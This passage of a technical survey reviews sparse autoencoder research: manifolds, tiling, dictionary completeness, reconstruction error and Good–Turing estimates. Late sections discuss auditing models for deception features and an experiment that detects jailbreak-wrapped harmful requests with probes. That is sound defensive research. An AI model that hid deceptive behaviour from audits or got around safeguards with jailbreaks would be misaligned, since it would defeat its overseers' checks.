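The sum includes only the latents in S. The same few latents describe every point on the manifold, like coordinates on a map. In tiling, the alternative, each latent covers only a stretch of the manifold. In one form of tiling, shattering, different stretches have almost entirely different latents. In another, dilution, many latents overlap and no small set covers the whole manifold.

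*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its own research, gives temperature as an example. One latent fires for cold weather at one end of the manifold, and another for extreme heat at the other end. Neither label indicates that the two belong to a single scale.

To see when SAEs capture manifolds, the researchers built artificial activations out of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE came closest to capturing the shapes when it could use about four latents at once. With very few latents it shattered them, and with many more it diluted them.

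They then trained five SAE designs on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each, and measured how well small sets of latents could rebuild known manifolds. Accuracy kept improving as the sets grew well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, which is a sign of dilution. In the manifold for years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. But the last digit and the decade are also sensible concepts in their own right, so the model might represent a year by combining them.

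If SAEs scatter a manifold across many latents, listing manifolds requires regrouping those latents. Grouping them by similar direction is unreliable, because the axes of a manifold can be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by how they fire, since latents for a manifold's axes tend to fire together and latents for separate tiles rarely do. They used the Ising model from physics to separate direct links between two latents from links that run through a third. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for imprecision in scientific measurements. The researchers regard the method as a workaround. It also can't find a manifold for which the SAE has no latents.

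### Latents that add no new concepts

Tiling could also mean that a larger dictionary reveals no new concepts. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with four latents, along two perpendicular axes and their opposites, reconstructs every point exactly, with an average sparsity penalty of 1.27. If it instead has n evenly spaced latents and uses only the nearest one, the penalty falls to about 1 and the average squared error is roughly 3.3/n², or about 5 per cent with 8 latents and 0.6 per cent with 24. Each further latent lowers the error a little, but represents only a narrower slice of a concept already in the dictionary.

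Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that SAEs trained on a circle do tile it, with dozens of latents before the benefit runs out. They model an SAE as dividing a fixed number of latents among features so as to minimise

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. If every feature were simply on or off, each would need only one latent, and a dictionary of a million latents would find the million most common features. But the loss on a manifold may keep falling as more latents are assigned to it. If the manifold is common enough, these small reductions lower the total loss more than a first latent for some rare feature would. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off. An SAE with 100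 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly feature frequency and manifold loss fall. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each manifold falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. With that β and an α of 0.5, a dictionary ten times larger would find only five times as many features. With an α of 0.07, it would find 9.6 times as many, so the problem would hardly matter.

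Nobody knows the true α. Michaud and colleagues take 0.07 and 0.34 from research on how language models improve with size, and suggest 0.5 to 0.7 based on how quickly firing rates fall across the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs. The second estimate looks mistaken, because the slopes they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their formula. That would make α negative, in which case the problem would not arise.

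They also report a better reason for doubt. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre, as a feature varies in intensity, the SAEs stopped tiling. The SAEs gained almost nothing from having more than two latents per dimension, which is enough to cover each axis and its opposite. This is probably because of their thresholds. A latent that fires within 7.5 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1 would fire within 60 degrees at a distance of 2, and never at a distance of 0.5. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle in GPT-2 does vary in intensity. However, the SAEs in the tiling experiment all used thresholds. A Top-k SAE might go on tiling, because it ranks latents against one another, and the ranking around a circle can stay the same at every distance.

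If real SAEs placed thousands of latents along one curve, neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such neighbours in Gemma Scope. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were much more common in an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1, though some may have been duplicates. The Gemma Scope results make heavy tiling of simple curves unlikely in the language model they checked. They are weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions, which have room for many latents that are further apart.

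### Dictionaries made of blocks

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) instead made each dictionary entry a block, a small group of directions that switch on and off together. In one version, only the blocks with the strongest overall response stay on. Within an active block, the directions can combine in any proportions, including negative ones. This limits how many concepts are present but not where the activation lies within each concept, which removes the incentive to tile.

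On artificial mixtures of known manifolds, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in a manifold, while single latents in a Top-k SAE recovered about 53 per cent. These mixtures suited blocks by design, so DINOv3, an image model whose true features are unknown, was the harder test. Fel and colleagues compared the number of bits needed to describe a DINOv3 activation, as Ayonrinde and colleagues had done for ordinary SAEs. For example, naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming 64 active latents out of 32,768 takes about 664. If each block has four directions, both descriptions also include 64 strengths. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3's activations. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average.

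Their most striking example is from InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each responded to curved lines in a narrow range of orientations, and later found SAE latents that covered most of the orientations the neurons missed. One block covered every orientation, replacing a long series of entries with one. As a curved line rotates through 360 degrees, the block's activation goes around a loop once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three planes account for 89 per cent of the activation's variation. The activation is at the same point on the second loop when the line is turned by 180 degrees, which would explain why some of the neurons didn't distinguish between those two orientations.

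A list of blocks is shorter and keeps related latents together, but the researcher still decides how many blocks there are and how large they can be. A block with spare dimensions could also hold several separate features that tend to occur together. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, because its concepts may overlap or form hierarchies.

### Curves made of separate features

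Peng and colleagues argue that separate features can produce a curve in the activations if their strengths are correlated, so a curve doesn't prove that the network lacks separate features. Suppose a network has twelve month features with directions at right angles, and each month activates its own feature at strength 1 and its two neighbours at 0.5. Adjacent months then have a cosine similarity of 0.67, months two apart have 0.17, and the rest have 0. The months form a ring in calendar order when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, even though each feature is a single direction.

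To test this, they took the 366 dates from January 1 to December 31, without a year, and picked out twelve month-related latents in their largest Gemini dictionary. They plotted only how strongly each latent fired, not its direction, and the plot reproduced the curve in the original embeddings. The activations of eight colour latents also reproduced the embeddings' curve for 374 vivid colours, entered as hex codes, the strings that specify colours on web pages. These latents also fired on colour words in several languages and on paintings, so they were not just responding to the format of the codes.

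Peng and colleagues chose these latents and colours after exploring the data, which makes a good match less surprising. More seriously, tiles along a continuous curve would also fire in overlapping stretches, and their strengths would also trace the curve. The experiment therefore doesn't favour atoms over tiles, though it is a good answer to the claim that curves refute the atomic theory.

Larger dictionaries could help to show whether the twelve month latents are atoms or tiles along a curve. Atoms should remain as the dictionary grows, and their positions should be the same in SAEs trained with different seeds, whereas tiles could become narrower or shift along the curve. Evidence for atoms would require stable positions as well as a stable number of latents, because an SAE that had captured a continuous circle with a few axes would also stop adding latents.

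### What lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

Olah proposed testing this more directly by checking whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their circles normally had nothing between the days. When they wrote "very early" or "very late" before a day, its activation in Mistral moved towards the previous or the next day. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

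*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this interpretation, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the weekdays are closer to seven separate states. It found the same small shifts, but phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Nearly all the information about the time lay outside the plane of the circle.

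The model also did not use the small part that lay inside it. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size from late towards early, in a direction outside the circle, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier.

Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven clusters remained.

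Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed the output smoothly. Smooth changes from moving activations late in a network are therefore weak evidence that a concept is continuous. This also affects how to interpret a finding by Bhalla and colleagues, who moved activations along curves for temperature, colour and other concepts at layer 19 of the same model and saw the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" change smoothly.

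Together, the steps and the empty gaps make a good case that the days of the week are seven separate items. The steps alone are not conclusive, because part of the effect came from the model's probabilities for the names of the days, and researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. A dictionary could list the days separately, but seven unordered entries would leave out their arrangement, which experiments by Engels and colleagues suggest models can use to count forward from one day to another.

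Weekdays may be an unusually easy case for the atomic theory, since there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Such work could test whether shades between red and orange have activations between those for red and orange, and whether moving an early layer's activations through that region changes the network's behaviour gradually. If the behaviour jumps from one named colour to the next, separate entries would be enough. If it changes gradually, no set of separate shades would be complete, and the entry for colour would have to be the whole surface.

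## How much dictionaries miss and whether the gap can be measured

Researchers can't directly count the features a dictionary misses, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Instead, they check whether the dictionary includes concepts the model evidently represents, measure how much error the dictionary introduces when reconstructing the model's activations, or test the method on artificial data whose features they chose.

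### Looking for the London boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known search for missing concepts. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

To look for a latent representing Richard Feynman, for example, the researchers gave the model the words "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. The model described each latent from texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the description singled out Feynman. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't qualify, but one with "especially" in place of "such as" barely qualified.

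Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the 32 boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

A missing latent doesn't always mean missing information, though. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The model might represent Croydon in a similar way, by combining a feature for south London with a few others. The dictionary would then have no label for Croydon, but it wouldn't be missing a feature. The procedure could also overlook a latent that ranked sixth. In Cui and colleagues' example of two features that nearly cancel, the SAE ranks the feature that is actually strongest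 second.

The test can also overstate how much a dictionary captures, because a latent with the right description may fire on only a small part of what the description covers. In July 2024, Anthropic published a check on three latents from the earlier study, for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of text. In most snippets rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for a concept, that concept's latent did not fire on any token. The brain-science latent, for instance, did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue.

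Other latents seemed to fill some of these gaps. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent didn't. Another latent, for the history of tourist attractions, fired in every highly rated snippet about attractions. But the team could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining latents. A dictionary could therefore have an entry labelled "brain science" and still leave out much of what the model represents about brains.

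*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a way to run this kind of check on many latents. A language model writes new texts similar to those a latent fires on, and the researchers count how often the latent fires on them. The method doesn't use a description of the latent, so a low score can't be due to a bad description.

Coverage figures also need a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (*Decomposing Earth Embeddings*, 2026) supplies one for AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite observations into vectors. It counts a class as covered if at least one latent can tell members from non-members with a score of at least 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The SAEs covered between 111 and 146 of the 159 classes, while the raw coordinates of AlphaEarth's vectors covered 151 and principal components covered 153.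 These results come from single training runs on a non-language model, and 0.60 is a low threshold. Even so, an SAE that covers most of a list may still cover less of it than the raw coordinates it was trained on.

A related score gives a latent more credit the fewer kinds of concept it matches. For a random, untrained dictionary, the score rose from 16.3 with 64 entries to 133.4 with 1,024. More entries mean more chances of a match, which could also explain some of the improvement researchers see in larger dictionaries.

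All these tests require someone to decide in advance which features a good dictionary should contain, a limitation that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. Larger dictionaries generally did better, but the tasks couldn't test for features that nobody had thought of, like some of the chess concepts in AlphaZero.

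### Why rare concepts go missing

Templeton and colleagues also investigated why some concepts have latents and others don't. They chose about 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely did not.

In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fire at all. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a concept had an even chance at slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion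 tokens.

Training such a dictionary would take a very large amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

The rule summarizes the four categories they tested well, and it is consistent with the recovery theorem's result that common features are recovered first. It is less reliable for a dictionary 83 times larger, or for concepts without a one-word name, such as subtle deception, whose frequency can't be measured by searching a text for a word. The count of live latents also depends on the sample. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has a 43 per cent chance of not firing in 10 million,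 so some of the 22 million "dead" latents may only have been rare.

The rule also leaves unclear why a dictionary lacks a feature for a rare concept. The SAEs' training data was very similar to the model's own, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. The SAE may have seen too few examples to learn a feature the model has, or the model may never have developed the feature. The frequency curves look the same in both cases.

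In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argues that the features found so far may be a small minority. The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. Olah adds that models may have features for individual memorised passages, which would be very numerous and hardly ever active. He calls such features the dark matter of neural networks, because researchers might infer that they exist but never observe them directly without methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient.

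Olah counts things the model knows about and assumes that each needs its own feature. But the model could represent many of them as combinations of features. A thousand features, taken three at a time, give about 166 million combinations, far more than the number of coffee shops in San Francisco. The argument is more convincing for memorised passages, since there is little reason to expect a particular string of words to be a simple combination of other features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a full map of a frontier model might need "billions or trillions of features", a thousandfold range that leaves the number largely unknown.

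### What the reconstruction error contains

Researchers can measure reconstruction without a list of concepts. The usual measure is unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always predicting h̄. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left at most 35 per cent of the variance unexplained.

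Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, and fitted a curve to the results:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the unexplained variance, and C is the computation used to train the SAE as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. Using as much computation on the SAE as on GPT-4 would leave about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. The first term, 9 per cent, is constant, and halving the rest takes nearly 4,000 times more computation. A second fit, for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, gives a higher minimum of about 20 per cent with 32 active latents and 16 per cent with 512, however large the dictionary.

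These floors are extrapolations, and the two fits give different heights for them, but the curves fitted much better with a floor than without one. Gao and colleagues, who had not expected a floor, suggest that activations may contain noise or some structure that SAEs can't represent. If so, part of the error would remain even if the dictionary listed every ordinary feature.

The size of the error also doesn't determine how many features are missing. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for 5 per cent of the variance on that token. Leaving it out adds only 0.000005 per cent of the total variance to the error. A million such omissions would add 5 per cent, as would omitting one feature that accounts for 5 per cent of the variance on every token. A falling error doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE has found new concepts either. Michaud and colleagues showed that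 the error can fall because the SAE has cut one curve into finer pieces.

To test whether what an SAE misses matters to the model, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model runs, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a version of this test that compares the damage with that from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them ruins the predictions so thoroughly that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the damage by how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts as well as the original does with the SAE in place. With the same SAE, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation.

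The second figure is much more informative, but it is still an average over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only when someone asks about nerve gas would hardly affect it. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they note may be too short for a model's most interesting behaviour to appear.

Replacing an inventory's latents with descriptions loses more information. Gao and colleagues automatically generated simple descriptions of GPT-2's latents, based on the word patterns that activated them. They ran GPT-2 with the activation strengths these descriptions predicted in place of the real ones. At best, GPT-2 then predicted the next word better than a model that uses only the current word, but the descriptions still missed most of what the SAE had captured. More elaborate descriptions would presumably recover more of it.

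### Two kinds of error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate missing features from other kinds of error. They used linear regression to predict the error vector, h − ĥ, from the activation h, where ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of h. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Ordinary features missing from the dictionary should appear in the linear error if their directions are nearly at right angles to the others, because a linear map can then pick them out of the activation.

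Engels and colleagues applied this to several hundred SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B. Between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector was predictable. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. They therefore suspect that the linear part contains all the features a larger dictionary would find, and that the nonlinear part is something else that enlarging the dictionary won't remove by itself.

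To test this, they trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but are too small to show that nonlinear error contains no missing features. In some other layers, nonlinear error did fall somewhat as dictionaries grew. Both kinds of error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

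A small SAE's error on a token was also a good predictor of a large SAE's error on it, so researchers can identify badly represented text without training the large one. They still can't tell from the error which concepts an SAE has missed.

### When the encoder is at fault

Some of the error comes from the encoder, which computes how strongly each latent fires. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that an ordinary SAE encoder can't compute every strength correctly, even when the activations contain enough information to determine them.

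In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, let x and y be the activation's two coordinates. The strength of feature 1 is x + y/√3 when features 1 and 2 are active, and x − y/√3 when features 1 and 3 are active. An SAE has only one set of weights for each latent, so no single latent can compute this strength correctly in both cases. A slower method that tries each pair of features in turn gets both right.

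O'Neill and Klindt compared such methods on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. Sparse coding, which searches for the best feature strengths separately for each input, recovered those strengths more than 10 per cent better than an SAE. It also recovered the feature directions, which matter more for an inventory, about 10 per cent better. On GPT-2, adding a layer to the encoder reduced unexplained variance from 6.2 to 5.1 per cent, with about 40 latents active in both cases, and left the latents about as interpretable.

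*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that researchers don't understand well whether the directions SAEs learn are distinct enough for any encoder to recover a unique set of strengths. It proposes changes to the SAE meant to bring it closer to the guarantees of older dictionary-learning methods.

However, better encoders have not closed the gap in large models. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and used a search to choose the latents' strengths, unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent, and nonlinear error hardly changed. A more powerful encoder can also improve reconstruction without learning the features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the design that picks latents one at a time did this by exploiting overlaps between features.

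### Counting the latents that have not fired yet

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have yet to see. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) illustrates it with a zoologist on an island who records one animal at a time. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species:

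chance of a new species ≈ number of species seen exactly once ÷ number of animals seen

If an animal picked at random from the record had been the last to arrive, it would have been a new species only when no other recorded animal belonged to the same species. The share of recorded animals that are the only one of their species is therefore a good estimate of how often new species are still turning up.

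The same method would work for latents. Suppose researchers record 1,000,000 firings, and 20,000 latents fire only once. About 2 per cent of future firings should then come from latents that haven't fired yet. If the firings were independent, the typical error would be at most about 0.1 percentage points, no matter how many latents there are.

But firings are not independent, because many latents fire on the same token. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapted the method to observations that each have several features, such as a person's genome with its many variants. If feature i appears in each sample with probability pᵢ, the expected number of new features in the next sample, after n samples, is

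Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of new features in the next sample is the sum, over all features, of the probability that a feature is absent from the first n samples and present in the next. The expected number of features that appear exactly once in n + 1 samples is n + 1 times that sum, so dividing the number of features seen once by the number of samples gives a good estimate of how many new features the next sample will contain.

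If the million firings came from 10,000 tokens with 100 active latents each, the estimate is 20,000 ÷ 10,000, or two new latents on the next token. This agrees with the first calculation, since two is 2 per cent of 100. Ayed and colleagues prove an error bound that limits the typical error here to at most about 0.14 latents. The bound requires independent samples, so researchers would need to take each token from a different text.

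The estimate gives the rate at which new latents appear, not how many are left. Those 2 per cent of firings could come from a few thousand latents or from several million very rare ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses an extended version of the method to estimate how many items, such as mathematical theorems, a language model knows but has not yet produced. It counts the items that have appeared once, twice, three times and so on, and uses these counts to project how many new ones would appear with many more queries. The result depends on how many of the counts are used. For 100 times as many further queries as have already been made, an estimate based on two counts can't exceed about seven times the number of items already seen, while one based on six counts can reach 380 times that number.

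Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for the latents of an SAE. It would be an easy way to estimate how many of Templeton and colleagues' silent latents activate rarely and how many never activate. But it could not reveal a feature for which the dictionary has no latent, because it uses only the activation counts of latents already in the dictionary.

The method would address completeness more directly if each training run counted as one sample and the latents it found as the features in that sample. Paulo and Belrose found about 103,000 latents that appeared in only one of their nine Pythia-160M SAEs, so a tenth run should add roughly 11,500 new ones. The 96 GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues would allow a more precise estimate.

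Even this would count latents rather than features. If all the runs miss the same rare features, which could well happen when they share a design and training data, their agreement would make the list look more complete than it is.

### Tests where the answer is known

With synthetic data, researchers can count the features a dictionary misses because they know which features they put in. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic features whose frequencies varied widely, and Top-k recovered about five times as many features as each of the others. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so the difference did not show up in their reconstruction scores.

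Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger test set led to a similar conclusion. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of the five designs but reconstructed the activations poorly, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the most accurate dictionary. They estimate that the 16,384 features in this test overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, so the amount of overlap may be realistic even though the number of features is small.

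Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real models, where nobody knows the features. They trained handicapped SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, each latent's direction was random and fixed. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The handicapped SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known concepts from single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

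The second version is not a pure control, because its directions can still learn. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. But researchers usually require at least 0.7 for a match, so scores this close are a serious problem for anyone who uses them as evidence that a dictionary contains the network's features.

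*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to test SAE benchmarks. It takes 35 SAEs trained on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data and adds some with random weights, one with its directions shuffled, and a perfect SAE built from the 4,096 most common true features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the random and shuffled ones last. The perfect SAE still leaves out the other 12,288 features, so this set-up could also show whether a benchmark detects omissions.

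Researchers construct artificial data so that every feature is a direction, so success on it doesn't show that a language model stores its concepts as directions. Networks that play board games are a useful middle case, because the network is trained and anyone can check which piece is on which square. Engels and colleagues mention work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who measured the share of a board game's known features that SAEs learn. But researchers who know the facts about the board still don't know how the network represents them. It might have a single feature for a common arrangement of several pieces.

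Programmers can also translate a short program directly into a network's weights, so that they know every variable the network represents. But such networks are small and much tidier than any trained network.

### Proving that nothing is missing

None of these tests proves that a list is complete. A proof would have to rule out, among other things, an unlisted part of the network that responds only to inputs nobody has tried. Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

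Reading the weights instead of testing inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a network's inputs are 100 on-off switches. An engineer can set the weights so that one neuron fires only if the switches meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". The weights then contain the whole list, but to find out whether the neuron can ever fire, someone has to determine whether any of the roughly 10³⁰ possible settings meets all the conditions. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

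This result is about the worst case. Training may produce networks whose neurons are much easier to analyse than those of networks designed to be difficult, so a method could work well on trained networks without working on every possible network. But nobody has shown that large language models are easy to analyse in this sense.

Researchers could settle for a statistical guarantee. If they test 10 million tokens, drawn independently from some source, and the reconstruction error never exceeds a chosen limit, they can be 95 per cent confident that it exceeds the limit on fewer than 3 in 10 million tokens from that source. This guarantee limits the error but doesn't show whether features are missing. It also doesn't hold for inputs from elsewhere, such as a user trying to get around the model's safeguards. Some behaviour that a developer or an attacker has hidden in a network may escape every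 efficient inspection.

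## What an incomplete dictionary can establish

Researchers wanted a complete list of features mainly so they could rule things out. Elhage and colleagues hoped to become confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and thought that being able to go through all its features was the most promising way to do this. A complete list could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

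### Finding a feature and ruling one out

Finding a feature takes much less evidence than ruling one out. If a latent fires when a model deceives someone, and strengthening it makes the model more deceptive, then the model represents deception, even if the dictionary lacks many other features. The claim that a model has no feature for deception covers every feature it has, so checking a million entries of an incomplete dictionary without finding one doesn't establish it.

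Failing to find a feature in an incomplete dictionary is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a feature for some dangerous behaviour, and that the dictionary would include such a feature 60 per cent of the time, roughly the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found features. Searching the whole dictionary without finding one lowers the auditor's estimate from 10 per cent to about 4. But dictionaries mostly miss rare features, and a feature for an unusual kind of deception would probably be rare. If the dictionary had almost no chance of including it, an unsuccessful search would leave the estimate at about 10 per cent.

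Elhage and colleagues add in a footnote that they expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so the absence of a deception feature isn't quite what they want to establish. A model with no concept of deception could hardly follow a crime novel, for instance. It would be more useful to show that the model's deception features play no part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out particular computations. Researchers would need to know what each feature does to show this. They would also need the full list, because a deception feature might otherwise influence an answer through an unlisted feature.

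Another option is to train a network without superposition, so that listing its neurons would list its features. Elhage and colleagues did this easily in toy networks by penalizing the size of the activations, but the networks performed worse, in effect because they no longer represented their less important features. The researchers expected the loss in performance to be large for language models, which store information about many people and things that come up less than once in a million tokens.

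### Discovering concepts

Gaps in a dictionary matter less to someone looking for new ideas. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. The group includes all three people who later proposed the atomic theory. The argument doesn't depend on that theory, since a latent can lead to a useful idea whether or not it is an atom.

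Someone acting on a known concept starts with that concept, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs, while someone trying to discover a concept starts with a question, such as what popular headlines have in common. The concept that answers the question may be a familiar one, such as surprise, even if the researcher didn't know that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach also showed, surprisingly, that people comparing chatbot answers often preferred toxic ones and often rejected ones that stressed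 environmental sustainability.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues made similar discoveries inside a language model, using a close relative of SAEs. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature represented a last digit of 5 and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus 50. It would have been hard to know in advance to look for these features.

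A faulty dictionary does little harm here because researchers can check the result without it. Once they suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can label headlines for surprise and compare the clicks. It doesn't matter if the latent fired on only half of the surprising headlines. If a latent is missing, they may miss an idea, but they won't be led to a false conclusion. They do need fresh data for the check, because if they test 10,000 latents against clicks at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

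One use Peng and colleagues propose for SAEs is finding undesirable behaviours in language models. An SAE can help find some of them, but an auditor who wants to know that none remain still needs a complete list.

### Comparisons with probes

When researchers know which concept they want to detect, they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAEs at detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words. The final test used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

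The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on these new prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latents did worse. Combinations of about 20 latents did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but fell behind on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

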